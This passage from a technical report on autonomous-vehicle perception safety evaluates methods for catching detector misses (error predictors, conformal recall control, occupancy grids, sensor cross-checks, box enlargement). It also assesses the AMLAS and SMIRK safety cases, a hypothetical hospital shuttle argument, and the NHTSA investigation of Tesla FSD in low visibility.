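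Three older alarms serve as baselines. One uses only the detector's confidence scores, LFR uses the raw activations of the last stage, and LF-ASH uses the same activations after suppressing the weak ones. Some earlier predictors instead estimated a frame's average precision, but one missed pedestrian can have little effect on that score.

Keser and Knoll tested their predictor on KITTI and BDD100K with two detectors, Faster R-CNN and DETR. DETR is newer and doesn't need to remove duplicate detections. AUROC here measures how well the predictor separates frames with a missed object from frames without one.

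| Detector and dataset | AUROC from the detector's scores | AUROC from the last stage (LFR) | AUROC of Layer Feature Attention | Error frames it did not flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 | 21.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 | 19.9% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 13.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 | 3.1% |

Layer Feature Attention has the highest AUROC in every row, but with DETR on KITTI it left 21% of the error frames unflagged at its chosen threshold, compared with 6% for LFR. The 3.1% in the last row is low, but the F1 score for that test, which combines the share of error frames flagged with the share of alarms that were correct, implies that about three in ten alarms came on frames without a miss.

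Each test used images from the same dataset as the predictor's training images. The predictor gave the most weight to the second stage on KITTI and to the third on BDD100K, so the signs of a missed object seem to depend on the recordings. An assessor has no reason to expect a predictor trained in one city to work in another until the developers have tested it there.

#### What the alarms cost on the road

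Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a similar predictor, *TRIM*, for a laser-based detector and reported its false alarms in more detail. TRIM reduces the detector's activations to 3,200 statistics per frame and reads them over several successive frames, because occlusion often builds up gradually. A frame counts as an error if a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the vehicle has no detection of the same class within 3 metres. This rule is closer to what matters for safety than one that covers the whole image, but it accepts any detection with a score above 0.1. If the vehicle used a reporting threshold of 0.3, a pedestrian detected with a score of 0.2 would be missing from the planner's input, but the training label would not count this as an error.

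The test set held 6,019 nuScenes frames from 150 scenes, and 918 of the frames contained an error. Using several frames instead of one raised the AUROC for detecting these errors from 0.686 to 0.704. The detector's highest score in the frame predicted errors worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects and therefore have a higher top score.

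| Error frames flagged | False alarms among frames without an error | Share of all frames with an alarm | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 28% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 55% | 22% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 79% | 18% |

The last two columns are calculated from the number of frames of each type. A vehicle that slowed at every alarm would have to slow in four out of five frames to catch 95% of the errors. Yatbaz and colleagues call TRIM a low-cost supervisory signal rather than a standalone safety mechanism, and their figures support that description.

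With such a predictor, a developer could claim that the vehicle becomes more cautious in a stated share of the frames in which the detector misses a road user. The predictor does not locate the missed object, so the vehicle can slow down but cannot steer around it. The share also covers all missed objects together. If 95 of 100 error frames contain a missed parked car and 5 contain a missed pedestrian in the lane, a predictor that flags 95% of the frames might flag none of the 5 with a pedestrian. Developers should therefore measure the share separately for misses that could lead to a crash.

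The predictor is most likely to miss objects that the detector's early stages failed to distinguish from the background, because it takes its input from those same stages. It can also miss objects that annotators overlooked, because the training labels marked those frames as sound.

### Lowering the threshold until recall meets a limit

Instead of predicting misses, developers can lower the reporting threshold until few enough remain. Conformal risk control, a relative of conformal prediction, gives a rule for how far to go. For each of *n* labelled calibration images, engineers calculate a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of objects missed at a given threshold. They then choose the highest threshold for which

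(sum of the *n* losses + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

The added 1 stands for the worst possible loss on the next image. With 999 calibration images and a limit *α* of 2%, the losses can total at most 19. The expected loss on the next image is then at most 2%, provided that this image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images and the loss never rises as the threshold falls.

For a 1% limit, the rule needs 99 images with zero loss, while Learn then Test needs 299. The rule needs less data because, like conformal prediction, it limits the loss only on average over possible calibration sets.

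In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) extended the rule to the three steps of detection. They set the score threshold first, then a margin for enlarging each box, then a set of possible classes for each box. The margin and the class set depend on which boxes pass the threshold, and all three steps use the same calibration images. To keep the guarantee, they calculate two thresholds. They use the more cautious one, which keeps more boxes, in operation, and the slightly stricter one to fit the margin and the class sets.

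#### How many boxes the guarantee costs

The experiments used 2,500 COCO images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. One version of the loss is 1 whenever an image has fewer boxes than objects. The other, more lenient version is the shortfall divided by the number of objects.

| Detector and limit | Boxes per image, strict loss | Boxes per image, lenient loss |
|---|---|---|
| DETR, 2% | 26.4 | 18.9 |
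| DETR, 3% | 24.0 | 14.4 |
| YOLOv8, 3% | 15.4 | 10.1 |

The measured losses for DETR at the 2% limit were 1.9% and 1.8%, so the guarantee held in the test. COCO images contain about seven labelled objects on average, so at least 19 of DETR's 26 boxes belonged to no object of their own. Andéol and colleagues state that their approach controls only recall and does not treat false boxes as a problem. A planner that braked for all of these boxes would hardly move, and a detector with this threshold would exceed almost any limit on wrong detections. Developers could keep two lists of boxes, a strict one for planning the path and a longer one that can only make the vehicle more cautious. They would then need evidence about how often the longer list slows the vehicle unnecessarily.

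Both losses count boxes without checking where they are, so an image with three pedestrians and three boxes on lamp posts has a loss of zero. The margin step has to compensate by enlarging boxes until they cover the objects, and the result depends heavily on how engineers pair boxes with objects. At an overall limit of 10%, one pairing rule for DETR enlarged the boxes by about 6% per side, while another, based on overlap, made them 29 times as large. A box that fills the image covers every pedestrian in it, so the guarantee can hold even when the boxes give the planner no information about where anyone is. A safety case that cites such a guarantee should also report the size of the margins.

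#### Why no threshold recovers an object without a candidate box

With the threshold at zero, the detector reports every box that survives duplicate removal. If none of these boxes lies on a pedestrian, the detector misses that pedestrian at every threshold. The share of missed objects is therefore at least the share of objects without a surviving box.

This floor can be high. The drone detector in the count by Sadoun and colleagues missed 4,930 of 121,982 drones, about 4%, for reasons other than a low score. Unless a low-scoring box happened to fit some of these drones better, they would stay missed at any threshold, and no way of setting the threshold could meet a 2% limit on missed drones.

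The mathematics has the same restriction. Andéol and colleagues can guarantee the limit for the threshold step only if the loss at the lowest threshold is already within the limit on every image. If no threshold meets the limit, their procedure returns the lowest one by convention, so an engineer who looks only at the output could mistake it for a guaranteed threshold. Developers should therefore measure the loss at the lowest threshold before anything else.

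Recall control lets a developer claim that, on images like those used for calibration, the expected share of objects lost to the score threshold is below a stated limit. The claim is useful when low scores cause most of a detector's misses. It does not cover objects lost before the threshold is applied, or images taken in fog if the calibration images were taken in clear weather.

### Showing that space is empty

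A detector treats the space where it finds no objects as empty. With an occupancy estimate, the vehicle may drive only where the system has evidence that the space is free. If a laser return comes from 0.8 metres above the lane and neither the road surface nor any detection explains it, the planner treats it as an obstacle. The return may come from a pedestrian, a fallen ladder or an animal that no detector class covers.

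The evidence for empty space comes from beams that pass through it. Software divides the surroundings into cells and updates the probability that each cell is occupied. Suppose a beam gets past a pedestrian in an occupied cell one time in five, for example between her legs, and practically always passes through an empty cell. If the cell starts at 50%, three beams that pass through it lower the probability of occupation to

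0.2³ / (0.2³ + 1) ≈ 0.8%.

This assumes the beams are independent. Three beams that pass through the same gap between her legs provide little more evidence than one. A beam that never returns is not evidence of empty space either, because a dark surface may have absorbed it.

#### Learned occupancy under fog and snow

Camera-based vehicles have no beams to count, so developers train a network to predict the occupied cells from the images. Such a network can be wrong about an empty cell just as a detector can be wrong about a background patch. A safety case that relies on it needs evidence of how good its probabilities are after conditions change. Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OCCUQ*. Their network takes images from six cameras and assigns one of 17 classes, including "unoccupied", to each of 640,000 cells. Each cell is half a metre wide, and together they cover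 an area 100 by 100 metres.

They measured uncertainty by comparing each cell's internal features with those of the training data, treating features as unfamiliar where the training data was sparse. They then used the scene's average uncertainty to adjust the temperature that corrects the scores. They tested this on nuScenes images and on copies with five kinds of artificial corruption, including fog, snow and missing cameras, at three levels of severity.

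| Correction of the scores | Calibration error, clean images | Calibration error, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.058 | 0.065 |
| One fixed temperature | 0.028 | 0.035 |
| Temperature adjusted to the scene's uncertainty | 0.020 | 0.017 |

The adjusted version was at least as well calibrated on the corrupted images as on the clean ones, which is rare among results on distribution shift. Heidrich and colleagues tuned the adjustment on the clean validation images, so the 0.020 may be slightly optimistic, but they did not tune it on the corrupted images.

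The predictions themselves got much worse, with the overlap between predicted and actual occupied space falling by about a quarter, from 0.329 to 0.242. A network can therefore keep its average calibration while missing many more obstacles. Most cells around a vehicle contain only air, so an average over all cells mostly reflects these easy ones. A standing pedestrian fills about four of the 640,000 cells, so an error there would barely change any of these figures. For a safety case, developers would have to measure how often the network predicts that occupied cells in the vehicle's path are free, separately for each condition.

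Heidrich and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty can detect corrupted input. Across all corruptions, the scene's average uncertainty separated corrupted from clean scenes with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for an ensemble of five networks. When only the front camera had a fault, the AUROC for the affected region was 0.58, close to chance. A dirty lens on one camera is a more ordinary problem than snow on all six, and it is when the vehicle would most need to identify which direction has unreliable input.

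#### Unfamiliar objects

An unfamiliar object is less of a problem for occupancy than for detection if the network marks its cells as occupied. In *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025), a network with good accuracy on familiar scenes often classified animals and garbage bags as bicycles or motorcycles with high confidence. That misleads a planner that predicts how a bicycle will move, but the cells still count as an obstacle. *ProOOD* (2026) links such overconfidence to the rarity of some classes in the training data and proposes treating both problems together. In *VoxSAOR* (2026), training several prediction heads on deliberately disturbed features improved calibration on several datasets. Neither approach removes the need to test whether the network marks an unfamiliar object's cells as free, the error that could lead to a crash.

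Occupancy estimates let a developer claim that the vehicle enters space only when it has evidence that the space is empty, and that this evidence is wrong no more often than a stated rate. The claim does not depend on the detector's class list or candidate boxes, but it fails for objects much smaller than a cell and for objects that the occupancy network misclassifies as empty space. A person hidden behind a van is in space that no beam or camera has reached, so the system must treat that space as unknown rather than free. This approach causes unnecessary braking, because steam from a manhole or spray from a lorry also produces returns that match no detection.

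### Comparing sensors and successive frames

If the laser detects a pedestrian where the camera detects nothing, at least one of them is wrong, and the vehicle can react without knowing which. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues built a monitor on this idea in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024). One network processes camera images and another processes data from a laser-based camera, and each lists objects with their class, size and distance. The monitor calculates a safety zone from the vehicle's speed and steering and compares the objects inside it. It reports an inconsistency if an object on one list has no counterpart on the other within set tolerances.

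Aslam and colleagues tried the monitor on a stationary model car at a scale of 1:8, in three scenes.

| Scene | Camera | Laser-based camera | Monitor's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden dummy outside the safety zone | Not detected | Detected | Consistent |
| Wooden dummy inside the safety zone | Not detected | Detected | Inconsistent |
| Traffic light inside the safety zone | Detected | Detected | Consistent |

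The monitor worked as intended in all three scenes, but three static scenes do not provide an error rate. None of them included a dummy that both sensors missed. The algorithm returns "consistent" when both lists are empty, so the monitor would have treated a road with such a dummy as empty. Both channels also used the same type of detector and took their distances from the laser-based camera, so a fault in its distance data would have affected both lists in the same way.

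#### What two sensors miss together

The benefit of a second sensor depends on how often both miss the same object. With invented figures, a camera and a laser scanner each miss 1% of pedestrians in clear weather, while in fog the camera misses 40% and the laser 30%. If 5% of encounters happen in fog, the camera misses 2.95% of pedestrians overall and the laser 2.45%. Multiplying the two averages suggests that both miss 0.07%. The correct calculation treats the conditions separately:

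0.95 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.30 ≈ 0.61%.

That is more than eight times as many. The estimate is still optimistic because it assumes the two sensors fail independently in fog, but one dense patch can hide the same person from both.

Fog is a serious shared cause because cameras and laser scanners both rely on light, which the droplets scatter. *WeatherOcc3D* (Doruk, Hussein and Ates, 2026) reports that cameras degrade severely in low light, while heavy precipitation scatters laser light back to the scanner. The paper's network relies more on the laser on rainy nights, which is reasonable when the rain is light, but in a downpour at night neither sensor is a reliable check on the other.

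Radar waves are much longer than light waves, so they pass through fog and rain more easily. In *RadarGSOcc* (2026), occupancy predictions from radar were more consistent in rain, sleet and snow than predictions from cameras or laser scanners. The comparison used a label-free substitute that measures how steady the predictions were, not how many obstacles they contained. A network that always predicted an empty road would get a perfect score. Developers who want to rely on radar in fog would need labelled recordings in fog, including some of pedestrians close to parked cars, because the cars' strong reflections can drown out a person's.

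A developer with two sensors can claim that the vehicle reacts when only one of them reports an object in its path. A claim about how often both miss an object needs a separate count of joint misses in each condition. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of pedestrians in fog are missed by both sensors takes about 3,000 independent encounters with no joint misses. The labels for this test should come from a source other than the two sensors, because pedestrians whom both sensors missed may otherwise be missing from the labels too.

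#### What earlier frames add

Successive frames provide another check. A tracker that has followed a cyclist for two seconds can keep her track when the detector misses her, because cyclists do not suddenly disappear from a road. In Salvi and colleagues' scenario, a crash requires 14 consecutive missed frames, and the tracker drops the stopped car after nine. At ten frames a second, the tracker covers a gap of 0.9 seconds, during which a vehicle at 40 km/h travels 10 metres.

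Keeping tracks longer would bridge longer gaps, but it would also leave more phantom objects after real ones have gone. A developer can claim that the tracker compensates for gaps up to a stated length, and support the claim by counting the detector's gaps by length in each condition. An object the detector has never reported has no track, so this check cannot help at run time. After a drive, however, engineers can search the recordings for objects that the detector first reported at close range on an open road. These objects were probably visible earlier, so the search finds misses that nobody had labelled.

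### Enlarging boxes to make up for poor placement

A detector may find a car but draw a box that covers only half of it, and the planner may then steer into the uncovered half. Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, calculated how much to enlarge a box in a camera image to rule this out. If the predicted box and the true box overlap by an IoU of at least *α*, it is enough to multiply the predicted box's width and height, keeping its centre fixed, by

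*k* = (2 − *α*) / *α*.

The worst case shows where the formula comes from. Let the true box have width *l*, and let the predicted box have the same height, start at the same left edge and have width *αl*. The overlap is then exactly *α*. Half the predicted width is *αl*/2, and the right edge has to move outwards by *l* − *αl*. The factor is therefore

(*αl*/2 + *l* − *αl*) / (*αl*/2) = (2 − *α*) / *α*.

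Schuster and colleagues prove that no other arrangement needs a larger factor. For a required overlap of 0.5, the factor is 3. If a car is 1.8 metres wide and its box is correct, tripling the width makes the obstacle 5.4 metres wide, which would block much of the next lane. Requiring an overlap of 0.9 lowers the factor to 1.22, but the guarantee then doesn't cover boxes with less overlap.

The planner's safety distance reduces the required factor only slightly, from 3 to 2.87 with a buffer of 50 centimetres on each side and a maximum car diagonal of 7.43 metres.

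Schuster and colleagues also measured how much a detector's boxes had to be enlarged to cover cars in 820 simulated training images. At an overlap of at least 0.5, the mean enlargement factor for the width was 1.08, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and the largest was 2.26. An engineer who took the mean plus six standard deviations would have chosen 1.78 and left at least one car partly uncovered. Rare placement errors can thus be much larger than average, which supports using the worst-case formula when the planner has enough space.

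The guarantee is valuable because it does not depend on weather or calibration data, as long as the overlap condition holds. A developer may claim that every object whose box overlaps it sufficiently lies entirely within the enlarged box, but still has to test whether the condition holds in rain. As *α* approaches zero, the enlargement factor grows without limit, and an object without a box leaves nothing to enlarge. Schuster and colleagues leave such objects to future work. The enlarged boxes therefore compensate for position errors on objects that the detector has found, and they should not count towards a target for objects it never proposed.

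### Which source covers which miss

The table is organized by the five points at which an object can drop out of a detector. "Yes" means that the source can react to such an object, though it may not always do so. Each entry still needs test results for the conditions in the ODD. The table leaves out people whom no sensor can see, because none of these sources can find them. Only driving more slowly near places where people may be hidden reduces that risk.

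| Source | No candidate box | Score below the threshold | Box deleted as a duplicate | Box badly placed | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-level error predictor | Yes, without a location | Yes, without a location | Yes, without a location | Yes, without a location | Yes, without a location |
| Recall control | No | Yes, with many false boxes | No | Yes, if it includes a margin | Yes, if it includes a set of classes |
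| Occupancy estimate | Yes, if the cells come out as occupied | Yes, if the cells come out as occupied | Yes, if the cells come out as occupied | Yes, if the cells come out as occupied | Yes, as an obstacle |
| Second sensor | Yes, if it detects the object | Yes, if it detects the object | Yes, if it detects the object | Yes, if the positions differ enough | Yes, if the classes differ |
| Earlier frames | Only if the object already has a track | Only if the object already has a track | Only if the object already has a track | Only if the object already has a track | Only if the object already has a track |
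| Enlarged boxes | No | No | No | Yes, above the chosen overlap | No |

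## Assembling the argument, assessing it and keeping it valid after release

A developer who has tested a threshold in each condition and counted the missed objects still has to connect those results to the claim that the vehicle is safe enough. AMLAS is a published method for doing this. The public safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system, follows AMLAS and includes a run-time check on the detector's input.

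### A template for the argument

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) comes from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, by its developers Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment in the vehicle. Each stage produces a fragment of argument with blanks for the project's own details. Together the fragments support the claim that the component satisfies its safety requirements in a defined environment.

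The worked example is a stop sign detector, for which an analysis of the whole vehicle gives three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent one in less than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. A case for an uncertainty monitor should also set separate limits for misses, false detections and position errors.

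The next stage combines the three limits into one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score averages over many reporting thresholds, but the vehicle uses only one, so a detector could reach 0.90 and still miss more than 5% of frames. Paterson and colleagues accept that developers have to show that the detector meets the three original limits. An assessor should ask for test results for each limit and treat the combined score as a tool for choosing between models.

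The example also lists six features that could affect the detector, such as rain, fog and the angle of glare, with three or four levels each. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and the data have to include every viable one. Recording 299 independent sequences for each combination, the minimum for a 1% limit, would take more than 500,000 in total. Developers therefore have to argue which combinations matter, for example low sun on a wet road, and test those.

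AMLAS recommends verification data that over-represent difficult but realistic cases. These data help expose weaknesses, but the error rate measured on them differs from the rate on the road, so developers cannot use them to select a threshold with a statistical guarantee.

### A published case with a run-time check

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Its ODD is a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a speed limit of 70 km/h. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a camera detector decides whether it is a pedestrian. A network called an autoencoder then compresses and reconstructs the area of the image around the detected box. The autoencoder tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, so if the error is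 large, SMIRK rejects the detection and the car does not brake.

The check is meant to prevent ghost braking, or braking hard for something that is not a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues had set the detector's reporting threshold so that it produced false detections in about 0.1% of the development images. On test images with cones and spheres, which were absent from the development data, the rate rose to 0.42%, and the check reduced it to 0.012%.

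Engineers who had not worked on the detector then ran a separate verification with new pedestrian figures and new shapes. These are the results within 80 metres.

| Measure | Requirement | Detector alone | Detector with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections | – | 330 | 23 |
| False detections per image | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian | – | 210 | 2,972 |
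| Five-frame windows with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as judged | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The check removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. However, their written requirement for misses is that 99% of five-frame windows have no more than one miss, and their results table allows 3% of windows to fail. Under the written requirement, the detector passes without the check but fails with it. An assessor should not accept the claim about missed pedestrians until the developers have justified the looser limit or changed the check.

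Retention is still 98%, but the rejections cluster. If the misses were scattered at random, about 0.4% of the windows would contain two or more, and the test found six times as many. Nearly all the rejected detections are of one figure, a male construction worker. The verification data also contain a woman and a child, but the results for men account for 2,546 of the 2,762 rejections. Perhaps the autoencoder treated the worker as unfamiliar because nobody in the development data wore work clothes. Borg and colleagues discuss weaknesses with distant children, people at the edge of the image and objects at close range, but not with road workers.

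All of these rejections occurred within 50 metres, where a car at 70 km/h has little time left. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it treats that object as an anomaly in every later frame, so a single rejection could cancel braking for the rest of the encounter. Tests of the complete system did not reveal this problem. SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, although in two the pedestrian started so close that the car still hit the pedestrian. Only four of the 25 scenarios used the construction worker.

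The evidence against ghost braking is thin as well. SMIRK never braked for a shape in 13 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were independent random draws, that would show only that the true rate of ghost braking is below about 21%. Borg and colleagues point out that their simulated scenes contain only what they put there, so the detector was never tested on the variety of bins, signs and shadows on a real street. They also stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The case is valuable mainly because its developers published enough detail for outsiders to find such problems.

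### An argument for a shuttle

In a hypothetical example, a shuttle carries standing passengers around a hospital site at up to 20 km/h, and nobody on board can take over. A camera detector triggers the brakes for pedestrians. An uncertainty monitor keeps doubtful detections from triggering the brakes, because a needless emergency stop can throw passengers to the floor. A laser scanner stops the shuttle for any solid object in its path, whatever the detector reports.

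The developers' top claim is that the combined risk of hitting a pedestrian and of braking unnecessarily meets the acceptance criteria in daylight, in dry weather or rain. They split this claim into seven sub-claims. They test three conditions: dry weather, rain and low sun. In each, at most 1% of the accepted detections may be wrong, and at most 10% of the pedestrians near the path may be missing from the planner's input. This gives six test results, so the developers divide an overall error probability of 5% by six and allow 0.83% for each. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is genuine.

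| Sub-claim | Evidence offered | What would defeat it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two limits follow from the accepted risk. | Simulations of the tracker and planner with errors at the limits | The developers chose the limits because the detector could meet them. | Accept |
| In dry weather, at most 1% of accepted detections are wrong. | No wrong detection in 500 independent sequences, none of them used to select the threshold | The sequences come from a few streets or days. | Accept |
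| In dry weather, at most 10% of pedestrians are missing. | 5% missing in 300 independent sequences, including those the monitor rejected | The labels omit people, or the test omits partly hidden ones. | Accept with a restriction: 10 km/h beside parked vehicles |
| The laser scanner stops the shuttle for a person whom the detector missed. | 600 staged crossings with the detector switched off, all successful | The same people are hard for both sensors. | Accept with a restriction: no multiplying of the two miss rates |
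| Both limits hold in rain. | 24,000 frames without a wrong detection, no count of misses | The frames come from only 60 sequences. | Refuse |
| Both limits hold in low sun. | 500 sequences without a wrong detection | The developers tuned the threshold on these sequences and did not report retention or misses. | Refuse |
| The monitor stops the shuttle when fog arrives. | 40 successful runs in fog from a machine | Natural fog differs, or the runs resemble one another. | Accept with a restriction: service stops when the site's weather station reports fog |

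Some safety cases borrow their limits. Borg and colleagues reused a 93% accuracy requirement from an example in AMLAS and then checked that it worked for SMIRK. A number from another project does not measure the risk that passengers and pedestrians face on this site, so an assessor should ask for the calculation behind the limit.

The evidence for dry weather is only just sufficient. With an error probability of 0.83%, 500 sequences without a wrong detection show that the rate of wrong detections is below 0.95%. The test for missed pedestrians needed at least 287 sequences at the measured miss rate of 5%. Both results count the monitor's rejections. The detector found 97% of the pedestrians and the monitor kept 98% of those, which leaves about 5% missed. The test contained no people stepping out from behind parked vans. The lower speed near parked vans gives the laser scanner more time to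 react once people appear, and the developers can apply to lift this restriction when they have recorded enough such cases.

The rain result looks strong only because the developers counted frames rather than sequences. Sixty sequences without an error show only that the error rate is below about 7.7%, so the assessor treats rain as not verified and rejects the claim. For low sun, the developers have enough recordings but have used them twice. They can repair the argument by testing on new recordings, and until they do, the shuttle does not run shortly after sunrise or shortly before sunset.

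Each refusal narrows the ODD, so the developers need another sub-claim. Rain can start while the shuttle is between stops, and they have to argue that the shuttle notices it and can reach the next stop safely at reduced speed. They can't use the refused threshold to support this, but they could base the argument for those few minutes on the laser scanner and a very low speed, with staged tests in rain as evidence.

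### Doubt about the argument itself

The verdicts depend on judgements about sequences, labels and fog machines, and an assessor may want to know how much doubt these leave in total. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, examine where such doubt enters. An argument contains assertions about its context, its evidence and its inferences. For the shuttle, these could be that the site map shows every place where vehicles park, that the labels are complete, and that the list of triggering conditions omits nothing important. The draft of ISO/PAS 8800 provides for a separate justification at such points. This justification should give the grounds for the assertion, the remaining doubts and why they are tolerable.

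Burton and Herd also use a four-level scale of uncertainty taken from the economist Sheila Dow. For the claim about wrong detections in dry weather, the levels are as follows.

| Source of doubt | Example for the shuttle | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The error varies from one sequence to the next. | A limit that allows for the variation |
| Limited data | 500 sequences show only that the rate is below 0.95%. | More sequences |
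| Incomplete or unsuitable evidence | All sequences come from the summer. | Sequences from other seasons |
| Lack of knowledge about what causes errors | A reflective coat that nobody considered confuses the detector. | A search for new conditions, in tests and after release |

Confidence intervals cover the first two rows only. The other two depend on judgement, and several methods try to turn that judgement into numbers. Belief functions, from Dempster–Shafer theory, divide a total of 1 into belief that a claim is true, belief that it is false and an uncommitted remainder. Subjective logic, a related method, can calculate the three parts from test results. The remainder is the measure of doubt that Herd and colleagues give each situation, and *r* successes and *s* failures lead to beliefs of

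*r* / (*r* + *s* + 2) that the claim is true and *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2) that it is false.

A claim with 49 successes and 49 failures gets a belief of 0.49, a disbelief of 0.49 and an uncertainty of 0.02, while an untested claim gets 0, 0 and 1. An assessor who starts from even odds and records only a single probability would give both claims 0.5, even though the first component is known to be bad and the second hasn't been tested.

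#### Do the numbers add anything to a list of gaps?

The shuttle provides a simple test. After the two refusals, five sub-claims remain. An assessor might assign a belief of 0.95 to each accepted one and 0.8 to each restricted one. If the sub-claims are independent and all must hold, the belief in the top claim is

0.95² × 0.8³ ≈ 0.46.

A colleague who reads the same evidence but assigns 0.9 to the restricted claims gets 0.66, and the test results cannot show which of them is right. Burton and Herd make the same objection to methods of this kind. The methods need reliable confidence values for the parts of an argument, so they are themselves open to subjective judgement.

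The product also depends on how finely the author divides the argument. Ten independent steps with a belief of 0.95 each give 0.60, and twenty give 0.36, even if the evidence is the same. Multiplying gives too low a belief when the sub-claims share a source of doubt. If the only doubt about all five sub-claims is whether one labelling team did its job, and the assessor's belief that it did is 0.8, then the belief in the top claim is also 0.8, whereas multiplying would give 0.33.

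Combining several opinions can go wrong too. Suppose two reviewers investigate why the detector missed a group of people. One assigns a belief of 0.99 to glare and 0.01 to wrong labels, and the other assigns 0.99 to rain and 0.01 to wrong labels. Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine belief functions, keeps only the explanations to which both reviewers assign some belief and rescales the combined beliefs to sum to 1. It therefore assigns a belief of 1 to wrong labels, which both reviewers thought very unlikely.

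A plain list of gaps for the same shuttle would have three entries: no sequences with people behind parked vans, no evidence about people who are hard for both sensors to detect, and only machine-made fog. From each entry, the developers could see what to record and the assessor could see which restriction to impose, which they cannot see from the figure of 0.46. The numbers are most useful when they come from counted results, because they then separate untested claims from failed ones. In an argument with several hundred claims, they could also help an assessor find those with the largest uncommitted share, but they should not serve as a pass mark.

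### Indicators for the monitor in operation

The developers need safety performance indicators to check whether the accepted claims stay true once the shuttle is in service. *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (Laxman, Jiby and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to derive these indicators from the safety case. Developers first represent the doubt in each claim with Dempster–Shafer theory, then look for defeaters, then define indicators that would reveal those defeaters in field data. Indicators for detailed sub-claims can show a violation before an accident.

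Laxman and colleagues demonstrate the method on a system that assists with driving through construction zones. This single case study shows how the steps fit together, but not whether the resulting indicators give warning in time. Belief functions are more useful in this method than for calculating an overall score, since a large uncommitted share can mark a claim that needs watching. Someone who understands the system still has to identify the defeater. For the shuttle, the defeater "the lens has aged since the engineers set the threshold" could lead to a daily test in which the shuttle passes a dummy at the depot. Staff know where the dummy stands, so they can record its score without labelling anything.

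| Indicator | Claim it checks | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm rate: the share of detections that the monitor rejects, by weather and time of day | The threshold still suits the detector and the camera. | Automatically | A falling rate can mean easier scenes or a monitor that has stopped reacting. |
| Alarms without cause: rejected detections that later frames or the laser scanner confirm as people | The monitor keeps enough correct detections. | Automatically, with a sample for review | People who leave the view too soon for confirmation do not count. |
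| Late discoveries: people whom the laser scanner tracked but the detector reported late or never | Few enough pedestrians are missing. | Automatically, with a sample for review | People whom both sensors missed do not count. |
| Needless stops: emergency stops with nothing in the path | Few enough accepted detections are wrong. | Staff review each recording. | The events are rare, so a change takes long to show. |

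The last row shows why indicators based on accidents or emergency stops are slow. Suppose the safety case allows one needless stop per 1,000 hours, and a fleet of ten shuttles drives 100 hours a day in total. The developers should then expect three needless stops in 30 days. If they investigate whenever they count at least seven, they will do so in about 3% of months even though the rate has not risen. But if the true rate doubles, they have only about a 39% chance of noticing it within a given month. With 90 days of data and a trigger of 15, the chance of noticing rises to about 79%. Rejected detections are far more frequent. If the fleet meets 5,000 pedestrians a day and the monitor rejects 2% of them, a doubling from 100 to 200 rejections a day is visible almost at once.

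Without labels, vehicles can measure alarm rates, scores, gaps in tracks and disagreements between sensors. None of these is an error rate, and in Patel and Jung's rain data typical values hardly changed while the error nearly doubled. Developers therefore also need to label a random sample of recordings, including journeys without alarms, because when a monitor misses an error there is no alarm recording of it.

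### What happened when a monitor did not notice

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), has a degradation detection system that resembles the shuttle's fog monitor. It is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and alert the driver, who has to supervise at all times. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation after four crash reports. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the problem as a failure of this system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

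On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its preliminary investigation of about 2.4 million vehicles to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, relaying Reuters, reported nine incidents that could be linked to the problem. One was fatal and two caused injuries. NHTSA was examining six more incidents.

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the regulator's findings. In the crashes the regulator had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these the software also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The driving software and the component meant to detect impaired cameras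 therefore failed together, which is a risk whenever both depend on the same cameras.

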